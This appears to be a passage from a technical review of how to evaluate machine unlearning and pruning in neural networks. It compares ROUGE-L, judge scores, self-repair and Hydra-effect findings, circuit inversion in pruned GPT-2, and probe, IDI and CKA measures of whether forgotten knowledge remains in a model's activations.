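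ROUGE-L recall doesn't fall when nonsense follows the matching words. A judge that checks only for correctness can also overlook incoherent text. After unlearning with SimNPO, a method that lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, Llama-3.2-3B still answered 50.4% of Singh and colleagues' retained questions correctly, down from 60.1%. But its responses to general instructions had become highly repetitive, and when another judge compared them with the original model's, they had a win rate of 0.10, where 0.5 would mean equal quality.

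As with accuracy, damage is hard to detect with ROUGE-L if the original model scores low. In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested two models that handle images and text on text questions about TOFU's authors. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.098 on the retained questions before unlearning, and between 0.083 and 0.100 after five different methods. LLaVA-1.5-7B started at 0.352, and one of those methods reduced its score to 0.176. Qwen2-VL's steady score is therefore weak evidence that it was unharmed.

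### MANU: four scores for the same pruned models

MANU, the relative of selective pruning mentioned earlier, removes neurons, unlike the methods just discussed. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a method for models that handle images and text. Such a model may fail to give a person's details when a question comes with a photograph, but still give them when the question is text only. MANU therefore records how neurons in the feed-forward layers respond to both kinds of input.

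MANU calculates four kinds of importance for each neuron. Three measure how differently the neuron responds to the two kinds of input, comparing its mean absolute activation, how often it is active, and its root mean square activation. The fourth measures how much its activations vary. MANU adds the four, then ranks and prunes neurons by the same kind of ratio as selective pruning, with no training afterwards.

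Liu and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B, finetuned on profiles of fictitious people, and chose 10% of these profiles as the forget set. They measured the results in four ways:

- ROUGE-L, for written answers
- factuality, a rating of the same kind of answers by GPT-4o from 1 to 10, which covers both accuracy and quality
- classification accuracy, on multiple-choice questions
- cloze accuracy, for which the model has to fill in a missing detail about a named person, with an exact match required

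The forget set doesn't include any of the people in these results:

| Test set | Neurons pruned | ROUGE-L | Factuality | Classification | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained profiles | none | 0.582 | 5.44 | 46.7% | 28.5% |
| Retained profiles | 2% | 0.538 | 5.35 | 44.9% | 24.6% |
| Retained profiles | 5% | 0.478 | 4.39 | 41.6% | 22.6% |
| Retained profiles | 10% | 0.468 | 4.03 | 34.2% | 18.2% |
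| Real celebrities | none | 0.479 | 5.47 | 51.8% | 17.4% |
| Real celebrities | 2% | 0.466 | 4.32 | 48.0% | 15.7% |
| Real celebrities | 5% | 0.421 | 3.54 | 45.0% | 11.8% |
| Real celebrities | 10% | 0.378 | 3.39 | 43.1% | 10.3% |

All four scores fall as pruning increases, but some fall sooner than others. On real celebrities, pruning 2% of the neurons left 97% of the ROUGE-L score but only 74% of factuality's margin above the lowest possible rating of 1. Classification and cloze accuracy stayed closer to ROUGE-L, at 93% and 90%, so part of the fall in factuality may reflect poorer writing rather than lost facts.

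When pruning rose from 5% to 10%, ROUGE-L on the retained profiles fell by only 2%, while classification accuracy fell by 18% and cloze accuracy by 20%. Anyone who looked only at ROUGE-L would have concluded that the additional pruning did almost no harm.

The first 2% of pruning showed the opposite pattern on the retained profiles, lowering ROUGE-L by 8% but factuality by only 2%. The model may have changed its wording more than its facts. But cloze accuracy fell by 14%, so the model had probably lost some details too, unless it was giving them in a form that no longer matched the expected answers exactly.

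The four scores also lead to different conclusions about how selective the pruning was. At 10%, cloze accuracy fell by 10.3 points on the retained profiles and by 8.9 points on the forget set, so by this measure the side effects were larger than the intended effect. Classification accuracy was about 34% to 35% on both sets. The pruning looks considerably more selective if judged only by the written answers, which still scored higher on the retained profiles than on the forget set, at 0.468 compared with 0.425 for ROUGE-L and 4.03 compared with 3.10 for factuality.

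ROUGE-L can also be nearly the same for two unlearned models that differ in factuality. Liu and colleagues compared MANU with KL minimisation, which trains a model to do badly on the forget set while staying close to its old output distribution on the retain set. On real celebrities, MANU with 2% pruning scored 0.466 on ROUGE-L and 4.32 on factuality, while KL minimisation scored 0.462 and 3.13.

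No human rated these outputs, so we can't tell which score was most accurate in each case. Every figure is also an average over questions with and without images, which could hide a loss in only one format.

### Where ROUGE-L is still useful

ROUGE-L works best where the exact wording matters, as in tests for copied text. In MUSE's test of verbatim memorisation, the model continues the opening of a passage from a book, and ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the real one. Rezaei and colleagues report a score of 0.49 for OLMo-2-7B after training on all the books in the test, and 0.17 for a reference model trained without the books to be forgotten. One unlearning method lowered the score only to 0.43, so the model was still reproducing much of the text. A low score is less conclusive, because the model could retell the same passage in other words. Liu and colleagues warn that ROUGE can create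 a false sense of privacy.

ROUGE-L can also give a rough ranking of methods. Singh and colleagues ranked six unlearning methods on RWKU's forget set, first by ROUGE and then by the judge's verdicts. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the rankings differed only for two methods that tied on ROUGE but not under the judge. On ordinary questions, the top two methods swapped places, but their ROUGE scores differed by only 0.2 on a scale of 100. The scores themselves were much less reliable than the rankings. One method scored 1.6 on ROUGE, but by the judge's verdicts the model could still answer 22.1% of the questions. Part of this gap arises because the judge's figure counts a fact as retained if any of several rewordings of the question elicits it.

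For measuring side effects, ROUGE-L is most useful for finding outputs that need a closer look. An evaluator can generate answers to all retained questions before and after pruning, with greedy decoding, and use the old answers as references. An F1 of 1 means the two answers have the same words in the same order, so they need no further check. A judge model or a person can check the others, given the question and the correct answer. If there are too many to check, the sample should include answers that score just below 1, because a single changed word, such as the name of a city, may make an answer wrong.

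## Do similar outputs mean that the model still works the same way?

The measures so far all compare a model's outputs before and after pruning. The difference depends on both what the removed part contributed and how the remaining parts respond to its absence. If the remaining parts compensate, the outputs hardly change, even when the removed part contributed a lot to them.

### Direct and total effects

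An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. In a transformer, every head and every feed-forward layer adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. The final normalisation layer divides this total by a number proportional to its length, and the last weight matrix turns the result into logits. Apart from some details of the normalisation, the logit of the correct answer c is

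z_c = w_c · (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) / S + b_c

where o₁ to oₙ are the vectors that the components add, S is the scale used in the normalisation, w_c is the weight vector for the answer and b_c is a constant.

The logit is therefore a sum with one term, w_c · oᵢ / S, for each component. This term is the component's direct effect. Calculating it is known as direct logit attribution and takes only one run of the intact model.

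A component's total effect is the change in the logit when the model runs without that component. It includes the loss of the direct term and all the changes this causes in later components. If pruning removes one component, the logit shift is that component's total effect.

Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the correct answer's logit. After its removal, later parts of the network add back 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Removing two very different heads could cause the same fall:

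| Removed head | Direct effect lost | Change in later parts | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large contribution, mostly offset | −1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Small contribution, no response | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| No direct contribution, but later parts need its output | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two effects:

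self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

For the head that contributed 1.0, this is −0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7. For the head with no direct contribution, it is −0.3, which means later parts of the model worked less well without that head.

The distinction matters for further pruning. Suppose the 0.7 came from a backup head, which contributed 0.2 before the removal and 0.9 afterwards. An engineer who tests each head separately will find that removing the main head lowers the output by 0.3 and removing the backup lowers it by 0.2. Removing both lowers it by 1.2, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

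### The Hydra effect and its causes

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. This ablation should lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers also lose information they might need. For most layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

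Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which sometimes increased its contribution. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which often lower the top token's logit but lowered it less than before. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches networks to compensate.

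Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head raised the correct answer's logit. Researchers therefore can't use an average such as 70% to correct the logit shift on a particular example.

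They also found that some of the compensation needs no response from other components. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the old scale and S′ the new one,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · old logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 15, measured relative to the average logit, and removing the head subtracts 1.0. If the scale also shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 1.02 = −0.72, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than a quarter of the loss.

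Rushing and Nanda attribute about 30% to rescaling, but their paper is inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. They measured it as a share of the head's direct effect, while other passages describe it as a share of the self-repair. In the earlier example, where the head contributed 1.0 and self-repair was 0.7, rescaling would account for 0.30 on the first reading and 0.21 on the second. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

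Rescaling is relevant to pruning because pruning usually sets weights to zero. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing its output shrank the scale on all the tokens to which the head contributed most. Replacing that output with the head's output on unrelated text shrank the scale on 91% of those tokens. If constant terms are ignored, rescaling can't change the order of the logits, so it can make a logit shift look small without preventing the answer from changing.

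### Backups or counterweights?

Much of the later research uses one simple task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. This score compares only those two names, so the model can do well on it even if it would write a third word.

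In GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model from 2019, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise protected the answer, they held the backup heads at their old outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately, added together.

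Rescaling was not the main cause here. With the normalisation scale held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance.

The backups were also hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked all other heads by several importance measures and checked how well each ranking separated the known backups from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking from the intact model scored 0.665. Their own method, which measures how much a head's importance grows after the name movers are removed, scored 0.941. A pruning method that measures importance only once could therefore remove the backups first, with little visible effect, and leave the model much more vulnerable to the next cut.

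Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such parts stay inactive until they are needed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then set the signal in these core neurons to several levels between normal and fully reversed. A component that responds only when the core neurons fail would stay at its usual level until the signal was nearly gone. But 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal.

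Most of these 68 were counterweights, meaning they pushed the answer further away from the core neurons' signal as that signal grew. On this account, removing the source of the signal only releases opposition that was already present. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, but those tests reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and reversal is less likely to shorten the residual stream.

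In the earlier sum, if a later part always subtracts 0.7 from the head's 1.0, the head's net contribution was 0.3 from the start, and the observed drop measures it correctly. If a backup adds 0.7 only after the head is gone, the drop understates the head's contribution. Holding the later parts at their old outputs can show that their response protects the answer, but not which of these two accounts is right. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task behaved as counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one task, and from components they chose because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsity.

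Self-repair may also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on the name task and compared them at the point where each had lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. In the 410-million-parameter model, compensation slightly exceeded this loss, so the logit difference rose by about 0.05. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by about 0.38. The smaller model had more built-in opposition that could be released, and its other heads responded more strongly. If this holds for other tasks, a pruning method that looks harmless on a small model could damage a large one.

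Gupta and colleagues also found compensation after compression. They used a deliberately crude method to store each weight of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter model in 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. They did not damage the opposing heads, though, and ordinary pruning might remove some of those too.

### Twelve pruned versions of GPT-2

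*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* tests what pruning does to a mechanism that researchers already understand. It uses GPT-2 small and the name task, for which earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 heads. The circuit works roughly like this:

1. Early heads detect that one name, "John", occurs twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
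3. Name movers find the other name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
4. Negative name movers partly oppose this signal, and backup name movers compensate if the name movers fail.

The study used 12 pruned versions of the model, each with 30%, 50% or 70% of either its attention heads or its feed-forward neurons removed. These were chosen by magnitude (smallest weights first) or at random, and the pruned versions were not trained further. The task had 300 sentences built from templates, and perplexity was measured on 1,000 passages of simple stories. The unpruned model had a mean logit difference of 2.942, an accuracy of 94.8% and a perplexity of 11.54.

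The last column of the following table gives the direct effect of the name movers as a percentage of its value in the unpruned model, 3.576 logits. A negative figure means that these heads favoured the wrong name.

| Removed | Logit difference | Accuracy | Perplexity | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of neurons, by magnitude | −2.475 | 17.7% | 74.6 | −30.8% |
| 30% of neurons, at random | −0.896 | 35.6% | 102.1 | −8.5% |
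| 30% of heads, by magnitude | 0.200 | 51.4% | 23.4 | 9.2% |
| 30% of heads, at random | −0.706 | 36.4% | 140.1 | −8.9% |
| 50% of neurons, by magnitude | −1.318 | 33.7% | 262.3 | −10.9% |
| 50% of neurons, at random | −0.502 | 38.2% | 300.5 | −4.0% |
| 50% of heads, by magnitude | −0.199 | 45.7% | 41.2 | 0% |
| 50% of heads, at random | −0.593 | 31.0% | 140.7 | −5.3% |
| 70% of neurons, by magnitude | −0.692 | 42.2% | 18,934 | −4.4% |
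| 70% of neurons, at random | −0.038 | 47.9% | 1,126 | −1.2% |
| 70% of heads, by magnitude | −0.113 | 47.9% | 83.8 | 0% |
| 70% of heads, at random | −0.242 | 41.6% | 538.4 | −2.1% |

Guessing between two names would be right 50% of the time on average. With 300 sentences, a score within about six points of 50% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Pruning by magnitude removed 30% of one model's feed-forward neurons and left all 26 heads of the circuit in place, but the model then systematically preferred the wrong name. The direct effect of its name mover heads changed from +3.576 to −1.102. These heads still copied a name to the output, but from the wrong position. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. The removed neurons had presumably supplied information that the heads needed to tell the names apart.

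The study calls this failure "inversion". Removing half or more of the heads by magnitude had a different effect. It deleted the name movers themselves, which reduced their contribution to exactly zero, and those models were close to guessing.

The inverted circuit explains only part of the result. The published direct effects of the name movers, negative name movers, backups and S-inhibition heads add up to about −1.05, less than half of the logit difference of −2.475. The rest of the network must have contributed more towards the wrong name than these heads did.

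The explanation of why magnitude pruning did more harm than random pruning at this level is also inconsistent with the method. In the method, magnitude pruning removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, but the discussion attributes the damage to the loss of those with the largest. The measurements may still be correct.

The second method for examining the circuit was activation patching, which tests a head's influence on the answer. The study paired each sentence with a corrupted copy in which a different name replaced the second "John". It then ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's activations with those from the corrupted copy. If this changes the logit difference, the answer depends on that head. In all 12 pruned versions, the S-inhibition heads lost the most influence.

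Activation patching becomes less informative when a model is badly damaged. As magnitude pruning of neurons rose from 30% to 70%, the measured difference from the unpruned model shrank from 0.135 to 0.059 standard deviations, although perplexity rose from 75 to almost 19,000. The smaller difference therefore doesn't mean that the heavily pruned model was less damaged.

### Did the outputs miss the damage?

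The study argues that output measures can miss this kind of internal failure, and this is true of perplexity. The inverted model had a lower (better) perplexity than the model with 30% of its heads removed at random (74.6 against 140.1), although its logit difference was far worse. Most words in a simple story don't require a choice between two names, so perplexity reflects that choice only slightly. The inverted model's perplexity still showed serious damage, since it was more than six times that of the unpruned model.

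The task's own scores showed the failure, since the inverted model had the lowest logit difference and the lowest accuracy of all 12 versions. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, a large drop that the paper at one point describes as modest. An accuracy so far below 50% shows that the model was not choosing answers at random. Only the direction of the error was informative here, which is a good reason to report the signed logit difference along with the accuracy.

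Checking that all 26 heads were present would have been misleading. Comparing internal activations worked better. The study measured how similar each pruned model's activations were to the original's with CKA, a score that is 1 for identical activations. Among the four models with 30% of their parts removed, the inverted one had the lowest similarity, at 0.70, while the others ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. This comparison was enough to show that something was wrong, but identifying the problem required a detailed map of the circuit.

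The two models that scored 47.9% show another limit of accuracy as a measure, because pruning had changed them in different ways. In one, magnitude pruning had deleted the name movers. In the other, all the heads remained, but random removal of neurons had reduced the name movers' contribution to almost nothing. The two might respond differently to finetuning, since one still has the heads and the other would have to rebuild their function, but the study didn't test this. Their equal accuracy on one task also doesn't mean that they behaved the same in general, as their perplexities were 83.8 and 1,126.

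More importantly, none of the 12 versions kept its performance on the name task. The best scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing. The study therefore has no example of a pruned model that still does the task well with a broken circuit. Gong and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's outputs can be preserved when its internals change, because most of the logit difference remained after the three main heads were removed.

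Which parts a model can lose depends on the task. In the study's second task, the model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Feed-forward layers do most of this calculation. Removing half the heads by magnitude reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 53.5%, while removing half the neurons by either method reduced it to 0%. On the name task, removing half the heads this way had left the model close to guessing.

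These results come from one small model. Each random version is a single draw, so another seed could give different results. The pruning was also much cruder than selective pruning, since it removed at least 30% of the heads or neurons without regard to what they did. The study shows that inversion is possible, but not how often it would occur in unlearning.

### What a matching output can support

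A match on a representative test is evidence that the pruned model behaves like the original. If it gives the same answers as the original to a broad set of questions about knowledge it was meant to keep, users who ask similar questions should notice little difference.

The pruned model could produce identical logits for the whole vocabulary and still compute them differently. If pruning hasn't changed the last weight matrix, identical logits normally mean that the vector entering this matrix is the same, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has dimensions. But different components could have added up to that vector, as with the main head and its backup.

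In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) gives an example of a model whose internal features changed even though its average score improved. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, as Sharma did with aircraft photographs, to split the activations of Gemma-2-2B into features. Duan then stored the model's weights with 7 bits and compared each feature's activity on the same text before and after. Perplexity improved by 5.6%, but for 18.7% of the active features, the correlation between the old and new activity was 0.9 or less.

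None of these features had a correlation below 0.5, so they were degraded but still present. Oddly, perplexity improved at 7 bits even though it was 2.6% worse at 8 bits, which suggests that small changes in this score are partly due to chance.

Duan also pruned the model until its perplexity was close to that of a 6-bit version. The pruned model's perplexity was 6.1% higher than the original's, and the 6-bit version's was 4.0% higher. But 61% of the features had changed in the pruned model, compared with 49% in the 6-bit version. The two models therefore had similar, though not identical, perplexity but different amounts of internal change.

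Changes like these may be harmless. A pruned model can use another route to the same answer and be just as useful, and successful unlearning has to change the computation somewhere. The changes become a practical problem if the new route fails on other inputs or has no backup. A researcher who claims that the removed part was unimportant would need to show that later parts did not compensate for it, for example by holding them at the outputs they had before pruning. Showing that the model can be pruned further requires making the next cut and testing again.

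Matching outputs on the forget set don't show that two models work the same way internally, so some researchers train linear probes to look for forgotten classes in an unlearned model's activations.

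## Does a lower probability mean that the knowledge is gone?

A model may still hold information after pruning has made the correct answers on the forget set very unlikely. Earlier layers may still encode an answer that the last layer suppresses, or the model may give the answer in words that the evaluator did not score. Both can also happen on the retain set, where a model may seem to have lost knowledge that it still holds.

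### Suppressing a class in the last layer

The bias shortcut described earlier lowers a class's logit while the activations stay the same. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) explain how unlearning can do the same through w_k, the class's weight vector in the last layer. Late in training, the activations for images of one class usually cluster around an average μ_k, and w_k points in nearly the same direction as that average. Suppose gradient ascent then trains the model to get class k wrong. If the class averages stay fixed, Gao and colleagues prove that the best new weights are

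w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

The weight vector now points the opposite way. If w_k equaled μ_k before and gave a typical wolf photograph a logit of 10 for "wolf", a γ of 0.2 would change the logit to −8. The activations for wolf photographs would still form a separate cluster.

Gao and colleagues also froze every layer except the last and ran several unlearning methods. One of these methods trains the model to give random wrong labels to the forget set. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero whether it updated the whole network or only the last layer. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.9% after updating the whole network and 93.4% after updating only the last layer.

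Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, designed a method that changes only the last layer. They set the original model's logit for the forgotten class to minus infinity and trained the last layer to reproduce the resulting probabilities. This took about six seconds on CIFAR-10, while the five other methods they compared took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. Their method came closest to the retrained reference on a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It ranked second on how similar its output distribution was to the reference's. It was therefore one of the best methods when judged by outputs, although it had erased nothing from the earlier layers.

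Unlearning methods that can change the whole network may produce much the same result as changing only its last layer. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They applied each method once to all layers and once to the last layer only. The two versions had similar activations, and their output scores differed relatively little. Kim and colleagues suggest that this happens because adjusting one layer is simpler than reorganising the whole network.

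A classifier's activations can differ without changing its logits. In ResNet-18, the last layer turns 512 activations into only ten logits for CIFAR-10, so the activations can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses this property to prove that a model can match a retrained model's logits on every training image and still have different activations.

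### Reading the activations with a linear probe

A linear probe tests how much a simple classifier can read from a model's activations. Gao and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Freeze all layers of the unlearned model except the last, which the probe replaces.
2. Run labelled images of all classes, including the forgotten one, through the frozen layers.
3. Train a new linear classifier to predict the class from the activations.
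4. Measure its accuracy on the forgotten class and on the retained classes.

These are their results for ResNet-18 models that had to forget one CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | Output accuracy, forgotten class | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Excess over the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 1 |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 77.35% | 0 |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.57% | 0.91 |
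| Random labels | 0% | 92.49% | 0.91 |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 0.48 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% | −0.15 |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.09% | −0.62 |
| SVD | 0% | 61.80% | −0.93 |

The six unlearned models almost never recognised the forgotten class, but the probe still identified between 62% and 93% of its images. The probe did almost as well on the SalUn model as on the original model. SalUn uses random labels but updates only the weights most sensitive to the forget set.

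### A retrained model also lets a probe find the class

The retrained reference had not been trained on the forgotten class, yet the probe identified 77% of that class's images. A network that has learned to tell dogs from cats and deer responds to fur, ears and snouts, and wolves produce their own combination of these responses. The probe then learns from labelled examples which combination is called "wolf". High probe accuracy therefore does not prove that the model retained anything from the forget set. Simple classifiers can pick up some texture even from an untrained network, so Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) include an untrained network as a lower reference point in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*.

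What matters is how far the unlearned model lies from the retrained one. The last column of the table expresses this as a share of the distance between the retrained and original models:

excess = (probe accuracy, unlearned − probe accuracy, retrained) / (probe accuracy, original − probe accuracy, retrained)

The formula has the same form as the correction for guessing, with the retrained model's score in place of the chance floor. By this measure, the forgotten class is nearly as easy to read after SalUn as before. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old outputs on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set. After SCRUB, the forgotten class is slightly harder to read than in a model that never saw it.

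Gao and colleagues treat a score below the retrained model's as an improvement. They propose tying each class's weights to its average activations, so that a class can't be suppressed in the last layer while earlier layers still encode it. One version reduced the probe's accuracy to 31%, 46 points below the retrained model's. If the goal is a model that works as though it had never been trained on the data, 31% is too low, and the method may have removed features that other tasks could use.

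The comparison with a retrained model can also be inconclusive. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-100 class, the probe identified 85.2% of that class's images in the retrained model and only 75.0% in the original. An unlearned model that scores 75% could therefore be unchanged, or it could have lost more knowledge of the class than the retrained model did.

Probe accuracy also depends on how the probe is trained. Yong and colleagues also used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but their probe identified only 45% of the forgotten class in the retrained model. They trained it for just ten passes through the data with a small learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. When Jeon and colleagues trained a new last layer on 2% of the data, it reached at most 41% on the retrained model but over 82% on some unlearned models. With so few labelled examples, the new layer presumably depended more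 on how well the earlier layers already separated the class. Probe accuracies from different studies are therefore not comparable, but the differences between unlearned and retrained models can still be in the same direction.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues include the retrained model directly in their measure, the Information Difference Index (IDI). It is based on mutual information, I(Z; Y), which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Here Z is a layer's activations, and Y is 1 for images from the forget set and 0 for all others. The researchers estimate this quantity at several depths by training a further network on the activations. Then they add up the differences:

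IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

If the layers' values add up to 3.0 for the original model, 2.0 for the retrained one and 2.8 for the unlearned one, the IDI is 0.8. The retrained model would score 0 and the original 1. The method that changed only the last layer has an IDI of 1 because it left the other layers as they were in the original.

On CIFAR-10, SalUn scored 0.936, random labels 0.830, gradient ascent 0.334 and SCRUB −0.056, although all four had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero. The results for SalUn, random labels and SCRUB are close to those from Gao and colleagues' probe, which is good evidence that the difference between these three methods is real. But the difference may not hold for other tasks. On forgetting five ImageNet classes, SCRUB scored higher than SalUn, with 0.517 against 0.343.

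Because the IDI adds up signed differences, too much information in one layer can cancel out too little in another. It also measures only whether the activations separate the forget set from everything else, so it can't detect damage to the distinctions among retained classes.

### Comparing representations with CKA

CKA, which came up earlier in the pruned versions of GPT-2, compares all the activations of two models on the same images. Let X and Y be tables with one row per image and one column per activation, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

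CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

The matrix XXᵀ contains a similarity score for every pair of images in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is therefore high when images that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, even if the two models use different neurons to represent them. Suppose each model has one activation, and three images have values of 1, 1 and −2 in the first model and −1, −1 and 2 in the second. CKA is 1, because in both models the first two images have the same value and the third has a different one. If the second model's values were 1, −1 and 0, CKA would be 0.

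Kim and colleagues used CKA to compare their ImageNet models with a retrained one. They measured it on other image collections, including Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects:

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, retained classes | CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.898 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.916 |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.907 |
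| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 0.689 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.083 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image the most likely label among the other classes. Its outputs nearly matched the retrained model's, but its activations hardly moved towards the retrained model's. Its CKA was 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the original model, which had forgotten nothing. SCRUB and gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained one.

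All the unlearned models were more similar to the original than to the retrained model. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because only the unlearned models started from the original's weights. Choosing the classes to forget at random also made the test easy, since ImageNet has many similar classes that could preserve the same features. Kim and colleagues therefore chose forget sets of 100 to 300 classes that closely resembled those in the test collections. For pseudo-labelling and DUCK, the output scores hardly changed as the number of classes to forget grew, but the representation scores fell.

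### Zero accuracy at different distances

Two models retrained with different random seeds don't have identical activations either, so a CKA below 1 can be normal. Yong and colleagues measured this variation with ten retrained ResNet-18 models that had never seen one of CIFAR-10's classes. On images of that class, the CKA between pairs of them ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. On retained images it ranged from 0.91 to 0.94. They then compared unlearned models, and one further retrained model, with these ten:

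| Model | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, retained classes | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 98.20% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained | 0% | 98.74% | 45.14% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 98.98% | 46.02% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 70.24% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.36% | 83.38% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
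| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 74.68% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.55% | 54.18% | 0.017 | 0.044 |

All five unlearned models had zero accuracy on the forgotten class, but their CKA on it ranged from 0.017 to 0.627. None fell within the retrained models' range, which may be somewhat too narrow because the networks started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100. If all ten shared the same starting weights, they would resemble one another more than fully independent models would.

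Which method looks best depends on whether the probe or CKA is used. SCRUB almost matches the retrained model under the probe, but its CKA is lower than the original model's. POUR-P has the highest CKA of the five, yet its forgotten class is the easiest for the probe to find. The results can differ because the probe tests whether one class is separable, while CKA compares the whole pattern of similarities with the retrained model's. A low CKA therefore shows a difference from retraining, which may come from retained knowledge or from damage. For UNSIR, damage is the obvious explanation because its retained accuracy is 27.55%.

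### When probability moves to another wording

Language models have an additional way to keep an answer, because they can express the same fact in many sentences. The probability that a model states a fact in reply to question q is the sum over all these sentences:

P(fact | q) = Σ P(a | q), for every answer a that states the fact

The probability of one reference sentence is only a lower bound on this sum. Suppose a model is asked where an author was born:

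| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The author was born in Lima" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Other sentences that name Lima | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The reference answer has become 18 times less likely, but the model still names Lima 85% of the time.

Probabilities must sum to 1, so whatever the reference sentence loses must go to other sentences, and those that were already likely often mean the same thing. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls this the squeezing effect. The paper gives an example from TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and NPO, an unlearning method that lowers the probability of target answers but pushes less once they are unlikely. The model was asked which language an invented author usually writes in. The probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still replied that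 she mainly writes in English.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model not trained on this author might well answer "English". The comparison with a retrained model is more convincing. A language model rated how close the answers were in meaning to the original ones, and the answers after NPO were considerably closer than the retrained model's.

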